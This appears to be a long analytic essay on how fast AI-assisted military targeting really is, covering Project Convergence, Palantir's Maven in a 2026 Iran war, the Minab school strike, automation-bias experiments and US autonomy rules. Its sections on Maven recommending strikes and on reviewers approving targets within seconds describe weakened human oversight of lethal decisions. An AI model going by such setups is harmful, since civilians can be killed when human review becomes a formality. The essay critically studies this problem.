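The US Defense Department disputed a different part of the film, in which the defence secretary complains that $50 billion has bought a system with a 50% chance of success. The Missile Defense Agency responded on 16 October 2025 with an internal memo meant to keep its leaders from being "surprised" by the topic, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The agency wrote that its interceptors had "displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade", according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’*.

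Two weeks later, Senator Edward Markey's office (2025) released a letter in which he accused the department of misrepresenting its record. He cited the American Physical Society's figure of a 55% success rate in 20 tests since 1999. Grego (2025), in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, also counts 20 tests and says about half failed. She co-wrote the society's report, so her figures are not independent of his. She is also a long-standing critic of the programme, but her most useful point, that the agency held only three of these tests in the last decade, is easy to check. Interceptors that hit just 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all three.

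The agency's figure and Markey's can both be correct because they cover different years. Engineers may have fixed the early faults, but three tests are too few to tell. If each interceptor hits 55% of the time, two will both miss about one time in five, so the film's outcome is believable. Firing four would reduce the chance that all of them miss to about 4% if they fail independently, but interceptors with the same design can share a fault. One of the film's interceptors has a malfunction that, by Grego's count, occurred in three of the real failures.

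Grego also thinks the film makes the attack too easy. Its missile comes alone, without decoys or jammers, and no real test has included countermeasures that would seriously challenge the system either. By contrast, the pilot in Martino's 1960 story had to deal with a jammer and more than two dozen fragments.

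## How fast are the systems in use now?

A figure for targeting speed can be accurate and still mislead, as the Missile Defense Agency's 100% test record did. "Seconds" may refer to how long a gun crew took to open fire or how long a warning took to reach a cockpit. The figure may come from a rehearsed test or a war, and the person quoting it may be a general or the head of a company that sells the software.

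### Project Convergence

In 2020 the US Army took 34 technologies to Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona for tests called Project Convergence. Before the main demonstrations, General John Murray, who ran the Army's modernisation command, said the Army had already had "some success" in firing artillery less than 20 seconds after a satellite detected a target, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. He said tens of minutes had probably been good enough against Iraq but would not be against Russia or China.

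Satellites in low orbit, Gray Eagle drones and ground sensors sent data to a command centre at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, where software processed it. An Army program called Firestorm compared the target with the available weapons (a howitzer, a Gray Eagle and a ground vehicle) and recommended which should fire. Staff officers would otherwise do this weapon-target assignment.

The Army gave the software a simple problem. Each demonstration used two sensors, two weapons and two targets, according to Lacdan's (2020) article for the Army's news service, *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. That leaves only four ways to give each weapon a target, which a sergeant could compare in his head. Getting the data from satellite to computer to gun was probably harder.

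It is also unclear whether the 20 seconds included the shell's flight. In Breaking Defense's account, the time ended when the artillery opened fire. Lacdan wrote that the teams' goal for the September demonstrations was to "see and hit" a target in under 20 seconds, which includes the flight. A shell averaging 500 metres a second travels ten kilometres in 20 seconds, so a howitzer could meet that goal only if the target were fairly close and the gun fired almost at once.

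Roque (2020) watched the 23 September demonstration for the defence publication Janes. *Lessons learned* describes the goal as cutting the "decision-making cycle" from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Roque thought the Army had "seemingly achieved" this, though the chain of events was sometimes too quick to follow. There were also multiple misfires, and people at the site began to ask whether the network was the single point of failure.

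The Army later gave a different baseline. In CSIS's *Project Convergence*, the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Lieutenant General James Richardson said that units fighting a mock enemy at the Army's National Training Center took about 14 minutes on average from a soldier seeing the enemy to rounds landing on the target. After the 2021 round of Project Convergence, he said, "we got that down to seconds", though he didn't say how many.

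The improvement is probably real, but the comparison favors the new equipment. The 14-minute figure came from soldiers who were also dealing with everything else that happens in a mock battle, while the times measured in seconds came from a planned experiment. According to Murray, programmers at Yuma in 2020 were rewriting the software every night to fix problems. A fairer test would send the same brigade through the same mock battle with and without the software. Richardson said the biggest lesson of 2020 was that many of the technologies couldn't exchange data at all. The Army spent the next year building a laboratory to fix this before taking anything back to the desert.

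### How Maven gets from a picture to a strike

The Maven Smart System is the closest US system to a working version of this idea. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the most detailed public account, but it relies partly on Palantir documents and official demonstrations, which present the system favorably.

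US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. The sources include drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Maven puts them on one map. Before Maven, analysts collected them from separate systems, some as printouts from terminals in different places.

Maven's computer-vision models search the video and images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts are responsible for checking the label. A user then selects the target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks nearby aircraft or other weapons. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack from the same screen and watch the result. Maven supports every step of the Air Force's kill chain, from find to assess, but it doesn't carry out the engage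 step itself; in the published demonstrations, a person orders the strike.

A language model lets users ask the system questions in ordinary English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. At the start of the Iran war, the model was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months.

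The best evidence that Maven helps is about staff numbers. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Even if the comparison is sound, it doesn't show that targeting became faster, and staff in an exercise are not under fire. CSIS also passes on an anonymous official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. The estimate comes with no starting time or definition of "targeting", so outsiders can't check either number.

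### Strike counts in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American operation, Epic Fury, began at 1:15 a.m. Eastern time. The first widely repeated number was 900 strikes in 12 hours. It came from Fox News correspondent Jennifer Griffin, who cited a Pentagon official, and it covered the United States "together with its partners", according to UNN's *US and allies launched nearly 900 strikes on Iran*. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) gives the figure as 900 missiles, but one strike can use several weapons, and none of them has to be a missile.

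CENTCOM reported more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Defense One (2026) attributes these to US weapons. Israel announced 500 targets for its first day, according to Airwars, which tracks civilian harm. The two figures add up to the 1,500 in the title of Forces News' *One thousand five hundred strikes in 24 hours*. The American targets that day included a girls' school in Minab.

CENTCOM repeatedly published totals of targets struck, but they are rounded, so the daily rates calculated from them are rough. The totals for the first days come from *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) and *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (Kurdistan24, 2026). The rest come from successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact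 Sheet* (2026).

| Days of war | US targets, running total | Average per day since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000+ | 1,000 | Defense One |
| 3 | 1,700+ | 350 | Phillips |
| 4 | 2,000+ | 300 | Terrill |
| 10 | 5,000+ | 500 | Kurdistan24 |
| 13 | about 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| 29 | 11,000+ | 310 | CENTCOM |
| 38 | 13,000+ | 220 | CENTCOM |

The first day's rate of about 1,000 targets did not last. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* also found that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. If software had been the main limit on American strikes, the rate should have stayed near 1,000 or risen as users got better with the software.

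Long planning is a good explanation for the first day of strikes on Iran. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called that day "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. American staffs had built up a list of targets and struck much of it at once. The strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also followed long preparation, since Israeli spies had reportedly hacked street cameras near his compound.

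Even a steady rate is a poor measure of the time spent on each target, because staffs work on many targets at once. The number of targets in progress equals the daily rate multiplied by the average number of days each one takes. At 400 targets a day, a staff that spends three days on each has 1,200 in progress at any moment, while one that spends ten minutes on each has about three. An outsider who sees only the explosions can't tell how long the staff spent on each target.

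Sensor-to-shooter time matters most for targets that turn up during the fighting. Caine said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were of this kind and that the military "immediately addressed" them, the Free Press Journal reported. That is a high rate, about 105 a day, but "immediately" does not specify a response time. The other two-thirds of the targets presumably came from lists.

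It is also hard to say how many of the US strikes were due to Maven. Terrill reports that officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. US forces hit about that many targets in total during that time, so the officials seem to be crediting Maven with every target that passed through it, including some that planners had chosen long before. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said the opening attack was twice the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to NDTV. The two comparisons may count different things, but if they count the same thing, Maven can't have caused a tenfold increase, because US forces managed half as much in 2003 without it.

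By July Cooper was telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources, as cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). O'Connor describes the war as still going on in late November, with Iran attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

### Hours, minutes and seconds

The strongest official claim about speed comes from Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In *Written Statement for the Record*, he told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had helped to "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds" in the war. He also said the Pentagon had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He did not define either interval. If headquarters still need hours to coordinate their targeting, the figure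 of seconds can apply to only part of the work, perhaps retrieving the data on a target or listing the weapons that could reach it.

Cooper said AI had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a serving Air Force officer, repeats this claim and adds a much more precise one from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command. Conley said AI had cut the time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. His figure covers a clear interval and comes from the war, and the gain could easily save an aircraft. But the process he timed ends with a warning to a friendly crew, not with weapons fire.

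Palantir's claims deserve more suspicion because the company sells the system. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said at a company event that a system that shortens a kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, according to Newsmax. When reporters asked how Maven was performing in Iran, Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment.

Some published figures have no visible source. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that Maven delivers targeting information in under a minute, down from 12 hours, without saying who measured it. NDTV reports a fall from as much as 72 hours to a few hours, also without attribution. The 72 hours may be the time it takes to prepare an air tasking order, which would make it a poor baseline for how long it takes to target a missile truck.

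The claim that Maven makes 1,000 recommendations an hour seems to have come from a slogan. NDTV describes "a thousand decisions" as a mantra for sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour, and identifying a vehicle as hostile falls well short of recommending a strike on it. The same article says Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options over the whole of the first day, or about 42 an hour. One officer judging 1,000 recommendations in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each.

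None of these statements includes a sensor-to-shooter time for a strike in Iran. The 20-second figure from Yuma is better defined than anything officials have said about speed in the war, despite the confusion about when the clock stopped.

### From one command to the whole military

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September, according to CSIS and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Every regional command uses it. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. His memo puts AI at the centre of the effort to link sensors and shooters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened Maven to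 all its commands, including the reserves.

Most of these people are probably not choosing targets. The Marines also file their situation reports through Maven, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The command that moves US troops and cargo used it to summarise the previous day in about 15 seconds, a job that had kept four or five people busy for hours. The command's own AI chief gave this figure, according to *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), and it could easily be misreported as a claim about strikes.

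The larger aim is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which would let any service's sensors pass targets to the weapons of any other service or of allies. The Pentagon has pursued it since 2019. For 2027, it asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. The Army is buying its own Next Generation Command and Control system, which also uses Palantir software. Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for that system on 5 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

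Progress has been uneven. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2, and that the services were duplicating one another's work and knew little about what the others had learned from their experiments. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that some of its sources questioned Maven's early impact as a command system. Assault Breaker also stalled over how the Army and Air Force would share a radar and a missile, and spending on software may not fix that kind of problem.

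### Ukraine, Russia and China

Iran could not contest American control of the air for long. Ukraine and Russia have been fighting each other with comparable sensors and weapons, so their war is in some ways a better guide to one between major powers. Ukraine's main network, Delta, puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map, and its gunners calculate their aim with tablet software such as Kropyva. The developers of another Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, claimed in 2022 that it had cut the time from a target report to artillery fire from about 20 minutes to about one. They had an interest in promoting the program, and their figure excludes the time needed to find and report the target.

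Small attack drones make this measurement less useful. The pilot sees the target through the weapon's own camera, so there is no separate shooter to find, and nearly all the delay is flying time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes six minutes to cover ten kilometres. Stanley told Congress that Ukraine now produces millions of drones a year, many costing less than $1,000. An army with that many can keep some in the air near the front and attack within a minute or two of seeing a target, without using a central computer.

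Russian practice comes from the Soviet idea of a reconnaissance-strike complex, in which sensors, command computers and precision weapons form one system. In Ukraine, Russian units use Orlan-10 drones to find targets for artillery and for the Lancet, a drone that dives onto its target and explodes. Combat videos show that this often works, but they can't be used to estimate the average time from finding a target to striking it, because editors choose where each video starts and leave out failed strikes.

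The evidence on China is mostly doctrine. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe "multi-domain precision warfare", in which networked sensors and computers find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct precision strikes at them. China last fought a major war in 1979, so no one has seen such a system work in combat. Exercises and arms-fair displays show what Chinese planners want and what Chinese companies hope to sell. American planners may still have to assume that the system works, and that assumption could affect crisis stability as much as the system's true speed.

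### What software does not shorten

Faster software doesn't shorten the time a weapon takes to reach its target. According to Caine, some of the American bomber missions against Iran took more than 30 hours round trip. If a missile truck appears while the bomber is still on its runway in the United States, it makes no difference whether Maven takes three seconds or three minutes to recommend that bomber. A crew already in the air near the target can use the faster recommendation, which is one reason air forces keep armed aircraft circling over a battlefield at great expense.

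Ground launchers also have to be within range of the target. One that must drive 20 kilometres to get there takes half an hour at 40 kilometres an hour. After firing, it usually has to move again, because enemy radar can trace its rockets back to the launch point. The computer can reduce these delays only by choosing a closer launcher, if there is one.

Tests tend to understate how vulnerable the links between sensor, computer and weapon are. Murray warned in 2020 that enemies would jam and hack the network and that the Army would not have "wide open pipes to push data through". Stanley told Congress that in the first days of the war Iran used drones and missiles to attack commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Pentagon now wants to put small data centres in containers near the front so that units can keep analysing their own video when the connection fails,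 but those units would still be unable to see a target that only a satellite had detected. Russia and China could do far more damage to American satellites and links than Iran could, so speeds achieved over Iran are probably close to the best case.

The United States ran down its munitions in Iran quickly enough to change how it fought. By the fourth week its forces were mostly using cheaper, short-range bombs, CSIS found. Small Wars Journal says this was possible because Iran's air defences had deteriorated. Against an enemy whose air defences still worked, the United States would have to keep using long-range missiles, which are scarcer and often take longer to arrive. Small Wars Journal attributes the pace of 300 to 500 targets a day to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop new targets. Stanley himself asked in September whether supply chains could support such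 a pace for months or years, and he admitted that the Pentagon had underestimated the length of wars before.

Legal review is the only delay on this list that software might shorten considerably. Maven can show friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map as the target, and Stanley says the Pentagon's AI agents already give guidance on the law of armed conflict in real time. This saves officers time looking things up. An officer must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain, which can depend on who is in the building at the time. If the target is a truck that has just parked beside an apartment block, someone has to make that judgment on the spot.

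## What does a person still decide when the machine sets the pace?

Suppose the truck beside the apartment block appears on an officer's screen already labelled as a missile launcher and paired with a weapon. The officer can approve or reject the strike. US officials call this human control. Admiral Cooper said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026). That may be true of the procedure, but an officer can follow it and still have little influence over what happens.

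To be in control, the officer needs enough time to examine each proposed target. They also need information from outside the system, because checking a label against the database it came from only confirms that the software copied it correctly. They have to know what kinds of mistakes the system makes. Stanislav Petrov could dismiss the Soviet missile alarm in 1983 partly because he knew the warning system was new and unreliable. The officer also has to be free to refuse, which is hard if their commander counts strikes per day and wants to know who is causing delays.

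### How long each reviewer has

At 1,000 recommendations an hour, one reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers, about as many people as the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, have 72 seconds per recommendation if only one person checks each. If two people must check each one separately, that falls to 36 seconds. To give each recommendation ten minutes with one reviewer, a unit would need 167 reviewers working without breaks.

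Maven averaged about 42 strike options an hour on the first day of the Iran war, by NDTV's figures. At that rate, a hypothetical team of twenty reviewers working around the clock would have had nearly half an hour for each option. The same software can leave a reviewer with seconds or half an hour, depending on how many targets commanders want and how many people they assign.

Reviewers can also spend more time on some targets than on others. If twenty people clear 900 routine targets in 30 seconds each, they have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible only if reviewers can tell which cases are difficult, and the school in Minab probably looked routine.

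The best-known claim about review times concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. NDTV reports that it profiled more than 37,000 people. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that he was a man, and that they knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. Twenty people working 12-hour days could review 37,000 names in less than a day at 20 seconds each, but would need almost 26 days at ten minutes each.

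Israel's military replied that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, based on later reporting by The Washington Post. They argue that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. Their footnote is hardly a full rebuttal, and outsiders can't settle the matter without Israeli records.

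The number of seconds may matter less than what the reviewers checked. Confirming that a target is a man would catch the error if a woman were now using a militant's phone. It would not catch the error if the software had confused the militant with a neighbour of the same name, even if the reviewer spent ten minutes on the check. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision came earlier, when commanders chose how much doubt to accept, and the reviewer approving a particular strike may have had no say in it.

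### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and fired on the airliner about seven minutes after it took off. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

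That account is slightly oversimplified, because military aircraft can also send the type of airliner transponder code that Aegis picked up, so the crew still had to interpret it. The error about altitude is harder to excuse. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the ship's own data showed it climbing. They had a few minutes and the right information, and the captain was free to hold fire, but they expected an attack and interpreted the evidence to fit that expectation.

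The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 look more like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute both accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

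The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and if the classification had been right, waiting could have killed them. They had little to check it against because the battery lacked communications equipment that would have shown them more of the airspace. A rule to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, which the computer had misclassified.

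### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wingtips and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

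People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The sample contained few experts, though. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

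In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Both figures are adjusted for practice scores, AI background and other differences. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians.

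These results are encouraging, but the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should help with this, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. Four of the experiment's nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each should have received AI advice about 524 times. The paper's percentage is based on 516 trials, nearly all of those with AI advice, so it seems to count cadets who kept their answer because the AI already agreed with them.

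For targeting, the most important limitation is that participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first, so the experiment may understate automation bias in a real targeting cell. A unit could copy the experiment by hiding the label until the analyst had made a judgement, though this would use up some of the time the software saves. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook things the software fails to flag. The cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, in conditions very different from the end of a night shift in a war.

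More accurate software could make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The more accurate system may still be safer overall. Suppose one system gets 10% of targets wrong and its reviewers miss a fifth of the errors. They will approve 20 wrong strikes in every 1,000 recommendations. If a better system gets only 1% wrong and its complacent reviewers miss half the errors, they will approve five.

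### Maven in Somalia and Syria

The Pentagon has used Maven long enough for researchers to look for an effect on civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars published with The Intercept, examines Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's AI in December 2017. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased afterwards and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so the study can't compare them with strikes that didn't and can connect the software to civilian harm only through timing. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes rose, which would probably have led to more civilian deaths with or without AI. The study is therefore evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes noticeably safer, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the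 increase in civilian deaths.

The casualty counts are also in dispute. As of early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars' estimate was far higher. The Pentagon's investigation of the El Buur strike found that the unit had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). Maven had reached Somalia about three months before the strike, and its role, if any, isn't public, so we can't assume that people killed these civilians without help from AI.

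Shabibi's account of a 2019 attack in Syria, which relies on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, is more specific about what the software did. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

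If Barakat is telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it. They wouldn't have had to make that judgment if Maven hadn't detected the vehicle. A commander still made the decision, but he made it during a raid, about a target the software had shown him.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN mission later reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval site and had once been inside its perimeter.

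The best-supported cause is an outdated record. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but officials described the findings to Bloomberg, whose account The New Indian Express summarises. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The officials also mentioned compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

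AI's role is much less clear. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. But former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI*, that the site was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be accurate if Maven ranked a site that was already on the list.

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but the public still doesn't know whether that person looked at a recent image, how long the review took, or whether Maven's recommendation made anyone less careful.

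More time alone might not have helped. Reviewers normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources, but they would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. An internet search could have been enough to raise doubts, because the school had its own website.

Defenders of military AI can use Minab to argue for more of it. Albergotti writes that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because software can compare images and search public records on a scale that people can't match. US Central Command seems to agree. It tightened its procedures after the strike and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The extra checks could well prevent another Minab, although Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects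 with only about 60% accuracy. An analyst would still have to look into each discrepancy the software found and dismiss the false alarms.

People have made very similar targeting mistakes without this kind of AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but its maps were out of date and the databases used to check the target didn't show the embassy's new address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target beforehand, but the strike went ahead. China never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

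Software can also give reviewers more time to think. Suppose an officer spends an hour on each target, 50 minutes collecting images and filling in forms and ten minutes judging. If software cuts the clerical work to five minutes, the officer can spend 55 minutes judging each target. But in a war, commanders will often want more targets instead, and at four an hour the officer again has only ten minutes to judge each one.

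### What US rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires all weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon has never formally defined this phrase, and Tan notes that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

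Under the directive, anyone who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must take it through a senior review, unless the weapon is exempt. The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) when the Pentagon released it, and it doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the previous version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for allowing waivers and for not covering the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes.

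The definitions leave some hard cases open. Tan imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The directive seems to treat this as a target that a person chose. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander's approval still covers what they find.

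A larger gap concerns systems like Maven. The directive covers weapons, and a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates an officer has approved is not an autonomous weapon, no matter how much software helped choose those coordinates. The Pentagon could therefore comply fully with its rules on autonomy while its officers approved targets after a few seconds' thought. The laws of war and the Pentagon's other targeting rules would still apply to those officers.

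In a memorandum reported on 8 June, President Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The new version was still not public in late September, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. The Post's anonymous sources also said that American and Russian diplomats had led a rewrite of a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, removing a provision that required people to review AI-selected targets before an attack.

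Congress may write stricter rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop these systems, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The military would also have to record how each system selected its targets, and log failures and near misses. These records would be especially useful after a strike like Minab, if the law covered targeting software as well as weapons.

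The Pentagon may not know how some of its systems perform once they are in use. GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects for a report in October, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. If nobody records a system's mistakes, the officers who use it will have trouble learning when to doubt it.

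## Does faster conventional targeting reward striking first?

The officer who approves a strike usually doesn't decide whether to start the war. Fast targeting could affect that decision too, if it makes a government that would prefer peace afraid to wait.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into war. In his example, a householder with a gun finds an armed burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

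### When fear makes an attack rational

The Office of Technology Assessment's reasoning about the temptation to strike first can be written as a formula. Suppose striking first costs a government *a*, being struck first costs it *b*, and peace costs nothing. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, it minimises its expected loss by striking when

$$p > \frac{a}{b}$$

With *b* at 100 and *a* at 60, it holds fire unless it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If new weapons cut *a* to 30, the threshold falls to 30%.

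*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives a more general rule that compares the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly holding back. In this example those losses are *a* and *b* − *a*. Peace is stable as long as *p*/(1 − *p*) is less than *a*/(*b* − *a*), which simplifies to the same threshold.

Schelling found that the two fears don't build a small initial worry into war if both sides calculate and know the same facts. Fear then either adds no risk of war or makes war certain. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or a mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, holding fire is worth 0.64 on average and attacking only 0.4, so both hold fire. If it is 80% for one side, the other does better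 by attacking, and the first side, knowing this, attacks as well.

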